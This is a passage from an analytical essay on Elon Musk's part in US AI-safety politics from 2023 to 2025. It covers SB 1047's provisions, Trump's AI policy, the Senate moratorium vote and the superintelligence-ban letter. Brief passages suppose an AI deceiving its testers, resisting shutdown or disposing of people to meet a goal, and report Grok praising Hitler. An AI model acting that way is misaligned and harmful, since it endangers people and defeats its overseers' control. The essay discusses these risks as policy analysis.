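Part of Musk's case is a genuine argument about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. An extremely capable system whose only goal was to reduce some harm that people suffer or cause could fully achieve it by getting rid of the people. His worry about deception is also reasonable. Developers who reward a model for statements that contradict its own evidence might teach it to deceive more generally, and then they couldn't rely on its answers when testing whether it was safe.

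In Zahn's *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (2023), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus says that Musk is right to see untruthful and unreliable AI as a safety problem, but that tying it to political correctness might be a mistake.

Marcus has a point, because the argument that a "woke" AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on its politics being progressive. An AI that cared only about preventing road deaths, or insults to conservatives, would have the same reason to do so. The danger comes from giving great power to a system with one overriding aim. A chatbot's answer to a bizarre question is also poor evidence that it has such an aim. It may have learned a clumsy rule about avoiding offence, and it might rank the two harms sensibly if someone worded the question differently.

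Musk's claim that chatbots lean left is better supported. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the experiment on distrust of chatbots described earlier, cites three studies that found a left-leaning slant in how chatbots discuss American politics. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zahn that Musk's complaint came from a view that most of the text used in training leaned left. But a slanted answer isn't necessarily a lie, since many political questions depend on values and have no factual answer. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that by "truth" Musk meant "agrees with me".

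Truth-seeking would not make an AI safe by itself. A machine with the goal of understanding the universe would still have a reason to resist being switched off. Even if it found people interesting, it might keep only a few to study, or use the Earth's resources for something else if it could learn more that way. Its developers would also still need a reliable way to give it that goal, the unsolved problem in the older argument.

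Slobodian and Tarnoff go further, saying that language models cannot seek truth at all because they only reflect the statistics of their training text. That seems too strong. Developers can make a model more or less accurate after its initial training, and the two writers themselves describe how xAI's staff adjusted Grok's answers. Their better evidence is that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, after xAI had instructed it to be "politically incorrect", which shows that removing progressive bias had not made it neutral.

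Musk's point about badly chosen goals was sound, but he illustrated it with an example that mattered mostly to one side. Jacobson and colleagues list the definition of a problem among the things that can make a new issue partisan, and Musk defined this one in a way that blamed the left for the danger. Conservatives uninterested in computer science might take extinction more seriously when it was presented this way. They might also conclude that the solution was a chatbot with fewer restrictions, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control.

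Conservative audiences heard at least two versions of Musk's message within a few days. Discussing the interview on *Fox & Friends*, Carlson said that the "deeper problem" was not that AI might enslave people but that someone could program it to lie "for political effect". Other conservative coverage stayed closer to Musk's original warning. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* opens with Musk saying that AI needs regulation or it could destroy humanity.

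### The Senate forum and Bletchley

In Congress, AI had not become a party issue. On 13 September 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed forum on AI with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 senators came to hear Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other guests. Schumer said afterwards that all the guests had raised their hands when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee.

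The most prominent objection came from Senator Josh Hawley, on the populist right, who said he would not attend and criticized his colleagues for letting the largest technology companies advise them in private. Hawley supported regulating AI and was already trying to do so with a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal.

Seven weeks later Musk attended an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, hosted by Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister. The Biden administration sent Vice President Kamala Harris. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration there that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On 2 November Sunak interviewed Musk in front of an audience in London, an event that GZERO Media (2023) called the summit's biggest celebrity draw.

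Most Democratic voters already disliked Musk by then, but leaders of both parties and a foreign government would still listen to him. That weekend, xAI released its first model to a group of testers, less than eight months after he had signed the pause letter.

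## 2024: backing Trump and California's AI safety bill in the same summer

In July 2024 Musk endorsed Trump, who had promised to scrap the main federal rules on advanced AI. Six weeks later he backed a California bill that would have put stricter rules into state law.

### The endorsement of Trump

On 13 July a gunman injured Trump at a campaign rally. Minutes later Musk tweeted "I fully endorse President Trump" (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk endorses Trump after shooting at campaign rally*). He went on to spend more than $290 million helping Trump and other Republicans (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*), about 29 times what he gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

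The Republicans had published their platform on 8 July, five days before the endorsement (The Washington Times, 2024). In it they promised to repeal President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The order required companies building the most powerful models to run safety checks and share the results with the government.

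Some of Trump's new supporters in the technology industry liked this promise. Fortune (2024) described a podcast on which Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained why they were backing Trump. Horowitz read the pledge aloud and said it sounded like a good plan. Musk's endorsement did not mention AI.

Neither candidate campaigned on AI extinction risk. Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need. Kamala Harris, who became his opponent later in July, had argued in London the previous November that "existential" threats should include a pensioner losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Trump had once called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", and Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) raised the question of whether Musk might persuade him to regulate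 it.

### A quarrel over the word "safety"

By then people in the industry no longer agreed on what "AI safety" meant. In the spring of 2024 the head of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI much smarter than people left the company, and critics said OpenAI was neglecting its promises in the rush to sell products. Sam Altman argued that releasing AI to the public was the best way to discover and fix its dangers. Yann LeCun thought the discussion was premature because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

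Conservatives separately complained that AI makers were overcorrecting for bias. Axios gave the example of an image generator corrected so heavily for racial bias that it might draw America's founding fathers as Black. Musk led the effort to redefine "safety" as removing such corrections.

The double meaning of "safety" offers one way to reconcile Musk's two endorsements. The Republicans attacked Biden's order partly as left-wing ideology, which was close to Musk's own complaint about chatbots. The California bill did not address bias or offensive speech. Someone who opposed safety rules on those subjects but wanted the kind in the bill could consistently support both repealing Biden's order and passing the bill.

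### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million, and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, to train such a model further. From 2027 a state agency could change the calculation thresholds but not the cost thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the full text.

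Legislators wanted to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition did not mention extinction, but the last category corresponds to loss of control and the weapons category to deliberate misuse, the two ways that people worried about extinction say AI could cause it.

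Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and tampering;
- be able to shut down the training, the model and every copy under its control;
- write a safety plan that explained how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and publish a version with sensitive details removed.

The developer then had to test the model before releasing it, and could not release it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a model escaped, or acted on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely, the developer had to tell the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

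The bill barred companies from punishing employees who reported dangers to the state. The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 percent. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

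### Who stood where

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists four sponsors, all Democrats. But the most prominent politicians who opposed it were Democrats too.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Scott Wiener | Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, San Francisco mayor London Breed |
| AI companies | xAI; Anthropic, cautiously | OpenAI, Meta, Google |
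| Investors | Elon Musk | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |

Andreessen and Musk endorsed Trump in the same month but took opposite sides on the bill. Wiener and Pelosi, who represented the same city, also disagreed on it. Breed announced her opposition on the same day that Musk announced his support, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*.

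Anthropic never explicitly supported or opposed the final version of the bill, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that it was too early for this kind of regulation. Wiener then accepted several of the company's amendments, including one that removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who misreported their safety testing. In August Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs", which *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) described as cautious support.

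Opponents argued mainly about innovation and who should make the rules. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes their fear that developers who give their models away would be liable for whatever other people did with them. Meta had the most at stake, because it offers its Llama models free for anyone to modify. OpenAI said Congress should regulate AI, not individual states. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought California's bills against fake pornography and undisclosed AI in election advertisements had "a firmer evidentiary basis" than SB 1047, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

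The worry about free models had some basis, since the bill required developers to consider how others might modify their work. But opponents overstated it when they warned of a "kill switch" in every downloaded model. Analysts for a California State Assembly committee pointed out that the shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled.

### Why Musk backed it

Musk announced his support on 26 August. He wrote that it was "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but that California "should probably pass" the bill. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes him as comparing AI to any other product that might endanger people. In a second post, reported in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024), he said he was only being consistent with what he had been saying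 for 20 years, though his well-known public warnings went back ten. He added that xAI's staff worked mainly in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too".

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Musk's support of the bill than for his call for a pause in 2023. The bill could have hurt his rivals more than xAI, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had far more users, and so more occasions for something to go wrong, and anything that slowed them down would have helped a newcomer. But xAI had raised $6 billion in May and had just opened a huge computing centre in Memphis, so it could easily have trained a model above the bill's $100 million threshold. Writing a safety plan and paying an auditor would also have cost a small company more, relative to its size, than Google. And unlike the pause, the bill would not have stopped rivals from training larger models while xAI caught up.

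Musk backed the bill even though he had already clashed with its author, Scott Wiener, over a California law that barred schools from forcing staff to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. On 30 September, the day after the bill failed, the right-leaning California Globe ran *Elon Musk on California's Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener* (Grimes, 2024), which celebrated and agreed with a new post in which Musk called Wiener "an utter scumbag". Musk was willing to side with a man he despised against investors who shared his choice for president, so he probably believed in the bill.

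Musk also had an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who had worked on the bill. Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm helped draft the bill and was one of its three official co-sponsors. He had advised xAI on safety since 2023, for a salary of one dollar a year and no shares, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024).

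Opponents did accuse Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, but over a different company. In July, Pirate Wires (2024) revealed that he had co-founded Gray Swan, which sold tools that developers might use to comply with the bill's auditing rules. Hendrycks said he would give up his stake and advise Gray Swan without pay. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and interviewed other supporters, plausibly guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement.

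Hendrycks and Wiener wanted a state law partly because they expected Trump to cancel Biden's executive order if he won. Wiener told Semafor that an executive order lasts only until another president changes it, and that Trump and his team did not care about protecting the public from AI. Hendrycks said it might make sense "not to ally with" Trump if he turned strongly against AI safety. Their reasoning makes Musk's position look stranger, because he was spending a fortune to elect Trump while supporting a safeguard against what they expected Trump to do. But if Musk also expected Trump to repeal the order, he had more reason to want California to act.

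### Whether the endorsement mattered

Supporters were delighted by Musk's endorsement. Astral Codex Ten's author was more excited about it than any other, because Silicon Valley opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats" and nobody could call Musk one. By Jacobson and colleagues' reasoning, an advocate like Musk could keep a Democratic bill from looking partisan. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* gave conservative readers his reasons and a neutral summary of the bill. Opponents directed their attacks at targets other than Musk. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, mocked the bill's links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to work on whatever does the most good and often focuses on extinction risk.

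There is no evidence that Musk changed any legislator's vote. The Assembly passed the bill by a final count of 49 to 15 on 28 August, two days after his post. But the state Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, months before he commented on it. After his endorsement, the Senate passed the amended bill by 29 to 9. Opposition had grown, most likely because OpenAI, Pelosi and the investors had spent the summer campaigning against the bill.

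The polls at first seem to offer better evidence of Musk's influence. In July, AIPI, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked Californians whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill if it passed (AIPI 2024). Sixty-six percent of Democrats, 40 percent of independents and 38 percent of Republicans said yes. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* put support for the bill in mid-September at 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans. Republican support had apparently risen by 15 points and Democratic support by only two, as one would expect if Musk had persuaded the right.

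The two polls used different questions, however. About a third of the people in the July poll were unsure. AIPI wrote the September questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and described the arguments on both sides before asking for an opinion, which probably helped undecided people choose. Independents, with whom Musk had no special standing, also moved more than Republicans did. Another September question did name Musk as a supporter, but alongside Hinton, Bengio, a newspaper and a trade union, so nobody can separate his influence from theirs.

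Wording affected the other polls as well. Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's co-sponsors, reported the highest support in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Bold Decision (2024), in a memo critical of the bill, reported that Californians preferred federal rules on AI to state ones by 51 to 25 percent. In both of AIPI's polls, one before Musk's endorsement and one after, more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it, but Democrats supported it more strongly. Musk evidently did not put Democrats off the bill, though many may never have heard that he backed it.

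### The veto

Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, which did not mention Musk, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the rules should depend on how people used a system, and should be stricter where it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

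Newsom was right that cost is a crude measure of danger, but that is a reason to add rules for small models rather than reject rules for large ones. Regulating by use also does little to prevent the harms the bill's supporters feared most, since a terrorist who adapts a model to design a virus will not comply with rules for users.

Astral Codex Ten suspects that Newsom's real reason for vetoing the bill was to repay wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This theory comes from the side that lost, and it rests largely on who owed whom a favour. Pelosi and OpenAI clearly did urge Newsom to veto the bill, and a Democratic governor had little reason to give more weight to the opinion of Musk, Trump's biggest supporter in the technology industry, than to theirs.

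California later adopted a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but would not require them to have that ability.

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters talked about working with trade unions and campaigners against disinformation to pass a much broader law. More than a hundred Hollywood actors and other celebrities had already backed the bill, and the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had covered it sympathetically. In the autumn of 2024, while Musk, the movement's most famous supporter, was campaigning for Trump, Ball warned that AI safety could easily become "just another generic left-wing cause".

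## November 2024 to 2025: power in Washington and a divided right

Trump's victory gave Musk regular access to the president-elect, and people who shared his fear of AI hoped he would use it. Within a week, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation started a petition asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI, as Feiner reported in *The push for Elon Musk to lead American AI policy* (2024).

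Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among those who hoped Musk would influence Trump's AI policy. In Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (2024), he compares losing control of AI to walking off a cliff and says that Musk's influence could bring stricter safety standards. When a journalist asked him at a conference whether Musk's views might shape Trump's policy, he answered "I hope so", according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024). Musk's support for SB 1047 encouraged him, but in PYMNTS's *Musk’s Influence on AI Safety Could Lead to Stricter Standards*, he says only that it is "not completely implausible" that Musk could persuade Trump.

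Others expected less of Musk, who was about to lead an effort to shrink the federal government. Owen predicted in *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?* that he would see AI as a cheap replacement for government workers rather than a threat that needed a new regulator. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) pointed out that his two complaints about AI could conflict. Under President Biden's executive order, the Department of Energy was helping Anthropic check that its models would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon, which was the kind of danger Musk had warned about. But a company that finds such a problem will probably train its model to refuse certain questions, and Musk and his allies often called refusals censorship.

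### Trump's advisers and first orders

Trump gave the main AI job to David Sacks, an investor who also became his cryptocurrency adviser. Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became an AI policy adviser. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for Trump in his first term and was close to Peter Thiel, took over the White House science office. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called this "close to a worst-case scenario for AI safety", because all three came from circles that had dismissed the danger and opposed regulation.

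Some of Musk's friends and former colleagues were now running AI policy, but they did not share his fear of the technology. Sacks had worked with him at PayPal, and Krishnan had helped him at Twitter after he bought it.

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan for keeping America ahead in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. It was a successor to the summit Musk had attended at Bletchley 15 months earlier.

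The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations were meant to remove rules, speed up the building of data centres and sell American AI abroad. It also recommended that government experts test powerful models for national-security dangers, and that agencies fund research into controlling AI and understanding how it works internally. This went further than Vance's speech had suggested, though the plan did not require companies to do anything.

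On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and politically neutral. One of the order's examples was a model that would not misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, very close to the example Musk had been using. Musk had left government by then, and it is unclear whether he had any part in the order. Still, federal policy now reflected his complaint about political bias but not his warning about losing control of AI.

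### What Musk did about AI in government

Musk's main job was to run the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a temporary office that cut federal staff and spending. He made few known interventions on AI, and the two important ones concerned Sam Altman.

In January 2025, on his first full day in office, Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on computing centres for OpenAI, alongside Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. Musk was in the White House complex at the time but had not known about the announcement in advance. He wrote on X that he had it on "good authority" that SoftBank "has well under $10B secured". Altman told him he was wrong, and added that what is great for the country "isn't always what's optimal for your companies".

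Some of Trump's staff were furious that an adviser had publicly attacked the president's project, according to *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk* (Nolan, 2025). Trump himself shrugged it off, saying that Musk "hates one of the people in the deal". Musk objected that Stargate lacked the money, not that it would help a company he distrusted to train far more powerful AI with no federal safety rules in place.

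In May he tried to stop another OpenAI project, a planned group of data centres in Abu Dhabi far larger than any single site in the United States. OpenAI was to be the first American tenant. According to Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown in *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, Musk told officials at G42, the Emirati company behind the project, that Trump would never approve it unless xAI was included. He also complained to White House staff. Trump and his officials reviewed the terms and went ahead about a week later than they had hoped. A senior official said that Musk had raised "concerns about fairness for all AI companies". xAI got a place on a shortlist of firms that could buy chips for use in the Emirates.

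Musk kept talking about the danger. In late February he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20 percent chance of annihilation. But this time he did not propose a response, whereas he had asked the governors for a regulator in 2017 and backed SB 1047 in 2024.

### Had he abandoned the cause?

In January 2025, Transformer reported that Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election. It argued that if he really thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, his failure to work on it was "a stunning abdication of responsibility".

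Republican voters would apparently have welcomed more involvement from Musk in AI policy. Transformer cites a poll by AIPI, the pro-regulation think tank that had asked Californians about SB 1047, in which 76 percent of Republicans preferred Musk's views on AI to Marc Andreessen's and 81 percent wanted Musk to spend significant time on AI policy. Many who chose Musk may never have heard of Andreessen, but the result makes it hard to argue that Musk kept quiet because he feared Republican voters.

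There is no public sign that Musk ever tried to influence policy on AI safety. His defenders could argue that he had less influence than people thought, since he lost over both Stargate and Abu Dhabi. But he did try in those cases, and even with little influence he could have made speeches about safety or posted about it to his enormous following on X.

His other priorities explain the silence better. Besides working on DOGE, he spent that winter attacking foreign politicians and defending visas for skilled workers, an issue on which he said he would "go to war". By his own estimate of the risk, AI should have come before either. But people often neglect what they say matters most, so this doesn't prove he was insincere.

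Musk also had a conflict of interest. He was suing OpenAI and competing with it, and both of his interventions would have hurt it. He could reply that keeping Altman away from powerful AI is a safety policy. In October 2024 he told Tucker Carlson that the most powerful AI should not be in the hands of "someone who is not trustworthy", meaning Altman. That distrust may explain his hostility to Stargate. It explains the Abu Dhabi affair less well, because he was willing to let OpenAI's deal go through if his own company got a share.

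Musk may also have lost faith in regulation. Since 2023 he had argued that the way to make AI safe was for the right people to build it. If he believed this, he had less reason to spend time on policy than on xAI. That would make his conduct consistent, although it is also the belief that best suits his business.

Musk may have argued for safety in private without anyone outside the White House knowing. On the public evidence, he still believed in the danger but did not use his power to address it.

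### The break with Trump

Musk left his government post at the end of May 2025. A few days later he called Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, "disgusting". By 5 June the two men were insulting each other in public. Musk said that Trump would have lost the election without him and endorsed a call for his impeachment, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies.

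Musk said he opposed the bill because it would greatly increase the national debt. Trump said Musk was really angry about losing support for electric cars. Trump had also just withdrawn his nomination of a Musk associate to run NASA.

AI was at most a minor cause. The Abu Dhabi deal, two weeks earlier, had gone against Musk and probably added to his resentment. The bill he was attacking also contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, of the kind he had supported in California, but that does not seem to have been among his objections. In fact one of his companies might have gained from this part of the bill. *The Senate Republican Budget Bill Adds Broadband Funding* (2025), by the Center for American Progress, explains that the Senate's version attached the ban to $500 million in new money for internet access, some of which could have gone to Starlink, Musk's satellite service. (The centre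 is a liberal think tank and opposed the bill.)

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was delighted by the quarrel. In NPR's *No ‘going back’ for Elon Musk after calling for Trump impeachment* (2025), he says that Musk could not return, which proved wrong. In July Musk announced that he would start a new party, but he did little to build it. He and Trump shook hands in September at a memorial for the murdered conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and in November he attended a dinner at the White House. Neither man treated AI as an issue they had to settle before reconciling.

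### Critics of AI on the populist right

Musk said little about AI policy, but others on the right discussed it extensively. Most did not repeat his argument, and several considered him part of the problem.

Bannon hosts *War Room*, a podcast with a large following among Trump's most committed supporters. In an interview with Billot (2025) for the website UnHerd, he named China, visas and AI as his three "red lines" for the new administration. He expected AI to take manual jobs and entry-level office jobs, and to strengthen both the Chinese state and America's richest men. He said these men had risen to the top "of the algorithmic age with no controls". Later in 2025 he complained that a nail salon in Washington faced more restrictions than "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", as Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* reports.

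Steve Bannon had despised Musk since before the inauguration. *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk's political influence* (Confino, 2025) describes his promise to curb Musk's power over the new administration. In OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), the quarrel centres on visas for skilled workers, which Bannon thinks are unfair to Americans. Although the quarrel did not start over AI, he told Billot that Musk was a "parasitic illegal immigrant" who wanted to "play-act as God", which is much the same charge that he and his allies make against AI developers in general. Even so, he was content for Trump to use Musk against the civil service for the time being.

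At the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual meeting of nationalist intellectuals and politicians, Senator Josh Hawley warned in September 2025 that AI would put millions of people out of work and give still more power to "tech barons". According to UnHerd (2025), he predicted a new caste system. He linked this to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human nature, and said that Americanism and "the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). As examples of harm, he cited chatbots from Meta and OpenAI that had talked to children about sex or suicide.

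Hawley's proposed laws go further than that speech. Later the same month he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing before release. The testers would look for signs that a system could escape human control. Hawley therefore takes the danger Musk describes seriously enough to propose a law on it, although he spoke to a conservative audience mostly about jobs, children and faith. By June 2026, when he published *Hawley Op-Ed* (2026), he had put his name to at least six AI bills.

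Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected mainly to the ban on state laws. But much like Musk, she also argued from uncertainty about what AI would become. In a post quoted by Fox News, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, so it was "potentially dangerous" to tie the states' hands. Greene backed Musk's DOGE project. She led the House subcommittee that worked with it, and on the day she denounced the AI provision she also warned Republicans not to oppose DOGE's cuts.

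Tucker Carlson is the most likely to have learned some of this from Musk, whom he interviewed about AI in 2023 and again in October 2024. Before the election, Carlson asked why people were allowing companies to build AI if they thought it would "extinguish the human race or enslave the human race". In September 2025 he pressed Altman on who decides what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong, a question closer to Musk's complaint about political bias than to the risk of extinction.

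The hostility at NatCon went well beyond these few people. Nguyen, in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, found that nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology and that almost every speaker was suspicious of it. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". He told an executive of the software company Palantir that the industry saw humanity as a biological "bootloader" for superintelligence. Musk had popularised that image in 2014 as a warning, and Miller used it as an example of what was wrong with people in the AI industry.

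Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, had by then worked on AI for the Trump White House. He told Nguyen that social conservatives used to trust Musk's chatbot, Grok, more than any other, but that Musk lost their goodwill when xAI released sexualised chatbot characters. Musk's having children with several women had not helped. Ball was describing activists at a conference, not Republican voters, most of whom still liked Musk after his quarrel with Trump.

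This counts against the idea that Musk brought concern about AI to the right. Bannon and Hawley had their own reasons, based on religion, jobs and years of anger at social media companies, and Bannon reached his conclusions while loathing Musk. At most, Musk may have made the subject familiar to conservatives through Carlson's programme.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

The budget bill gave these critics their first real chance to block a policy. House Republicans had added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with little public discussion, and the House passed the bill by a single vote in May. Greene voted for it before discovering the provision. She said she would not have voted for the bill had she known, and promised to oppose it if it came back from the Senate unchanged. Eric Swalwell, a Democratic colleague, criticized her for not reading the bill.

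Both sides claimed to be defending small government. Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position" because it would spare companies from 50 sets of rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Greene said the bill "destroys federalism" by taking power from the states, according to Fox News' *Marjorie Taylor Greene warns GOP members opposing DOGE cuts*. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general agreed with her, as did the hard-line conservative House Freedom Caucus and the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation.

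Senate rules allow a budget bill of this kind to deal only with money, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. A state that took any of the new $500 million for internet access while enforcing AI laws risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then negotiated a shorter ban of five years with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate. She soon turned against the compromise, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Center for American Progress. MarketBeat reports that when Cruz complained that China and "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased, Blackburn answered that Congress had failed to protect children and copyright, and that the states had acted.

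In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That same night, Trump wrote that without subsidies Musk would probably have to "close up shop and head back home to South Africa" (*Trump slams Elon Musk as his megabill drops AI protections*, 2025). Greene celebrated the vote in a post saying that "humans are safe for now" (quoted in The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

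The count exaggerates how united Republicans were. They had a narrow majority and every Democrat opposed the ban, so a handful of rebels could defeat it. Once its supporters knew they had lost, almost all of them, including Cruz, voted to remove it. Few of the rebels were thinking about extinction. The Markup and Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) list the rebels' reasons as fake videos, jobs, consumer protection and states' rights. The vote still shows that Republicans could defy the White House and the technology companies on AI, at a time when Trump and Musk were enemies and Musk was not leading the opposition.

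### A call to ban superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. Unlike the institute's 2023 pause letter, this one did not ask anyone to stop work on present systems.

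This time the institute had looked for supporters on the right. Bannon signed, and so did Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists two evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore called superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Other signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Paolo Benanti and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* identifies Benanti as the Pope's adviser on AI. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

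The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) presents Bannon's signature on the letter calling for a ban as a sign of growing unease among populists, at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts under Trump. The letter did not persuade those people. Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter, and Ball argued that only a world body with almost unlimited power could enforce such a ban, and that such a body would itself be dangerous. Tegmark replied that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had worked out the legal definitions. thezvi, who had signed the letter, goes through this exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and sides with the letter. Ball's objection is serious for anybody who has to write the law, but it does not show that building superintelligence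 quickly would be safer.

Musk did not sign. When a reporter asked Tegmark whether he had approached Musk, Tegmark said that he had written to the heads of all the major American AI companies and had not expected them to sign. He said in CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* that he felt sorry for them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". Musk had been the institute's most famous supporter in 2023, but Tegmark, its president, now spoke of him as one of the people governments would have to restrain.

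### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November, and Congress again failed to pass a moratorium (DLA Piper, 2025). The Verge noted how much power the draft gave Sacks, whom it described as the South African-born technology billionaire in the White House who was "not Elon Musk, but the other one".

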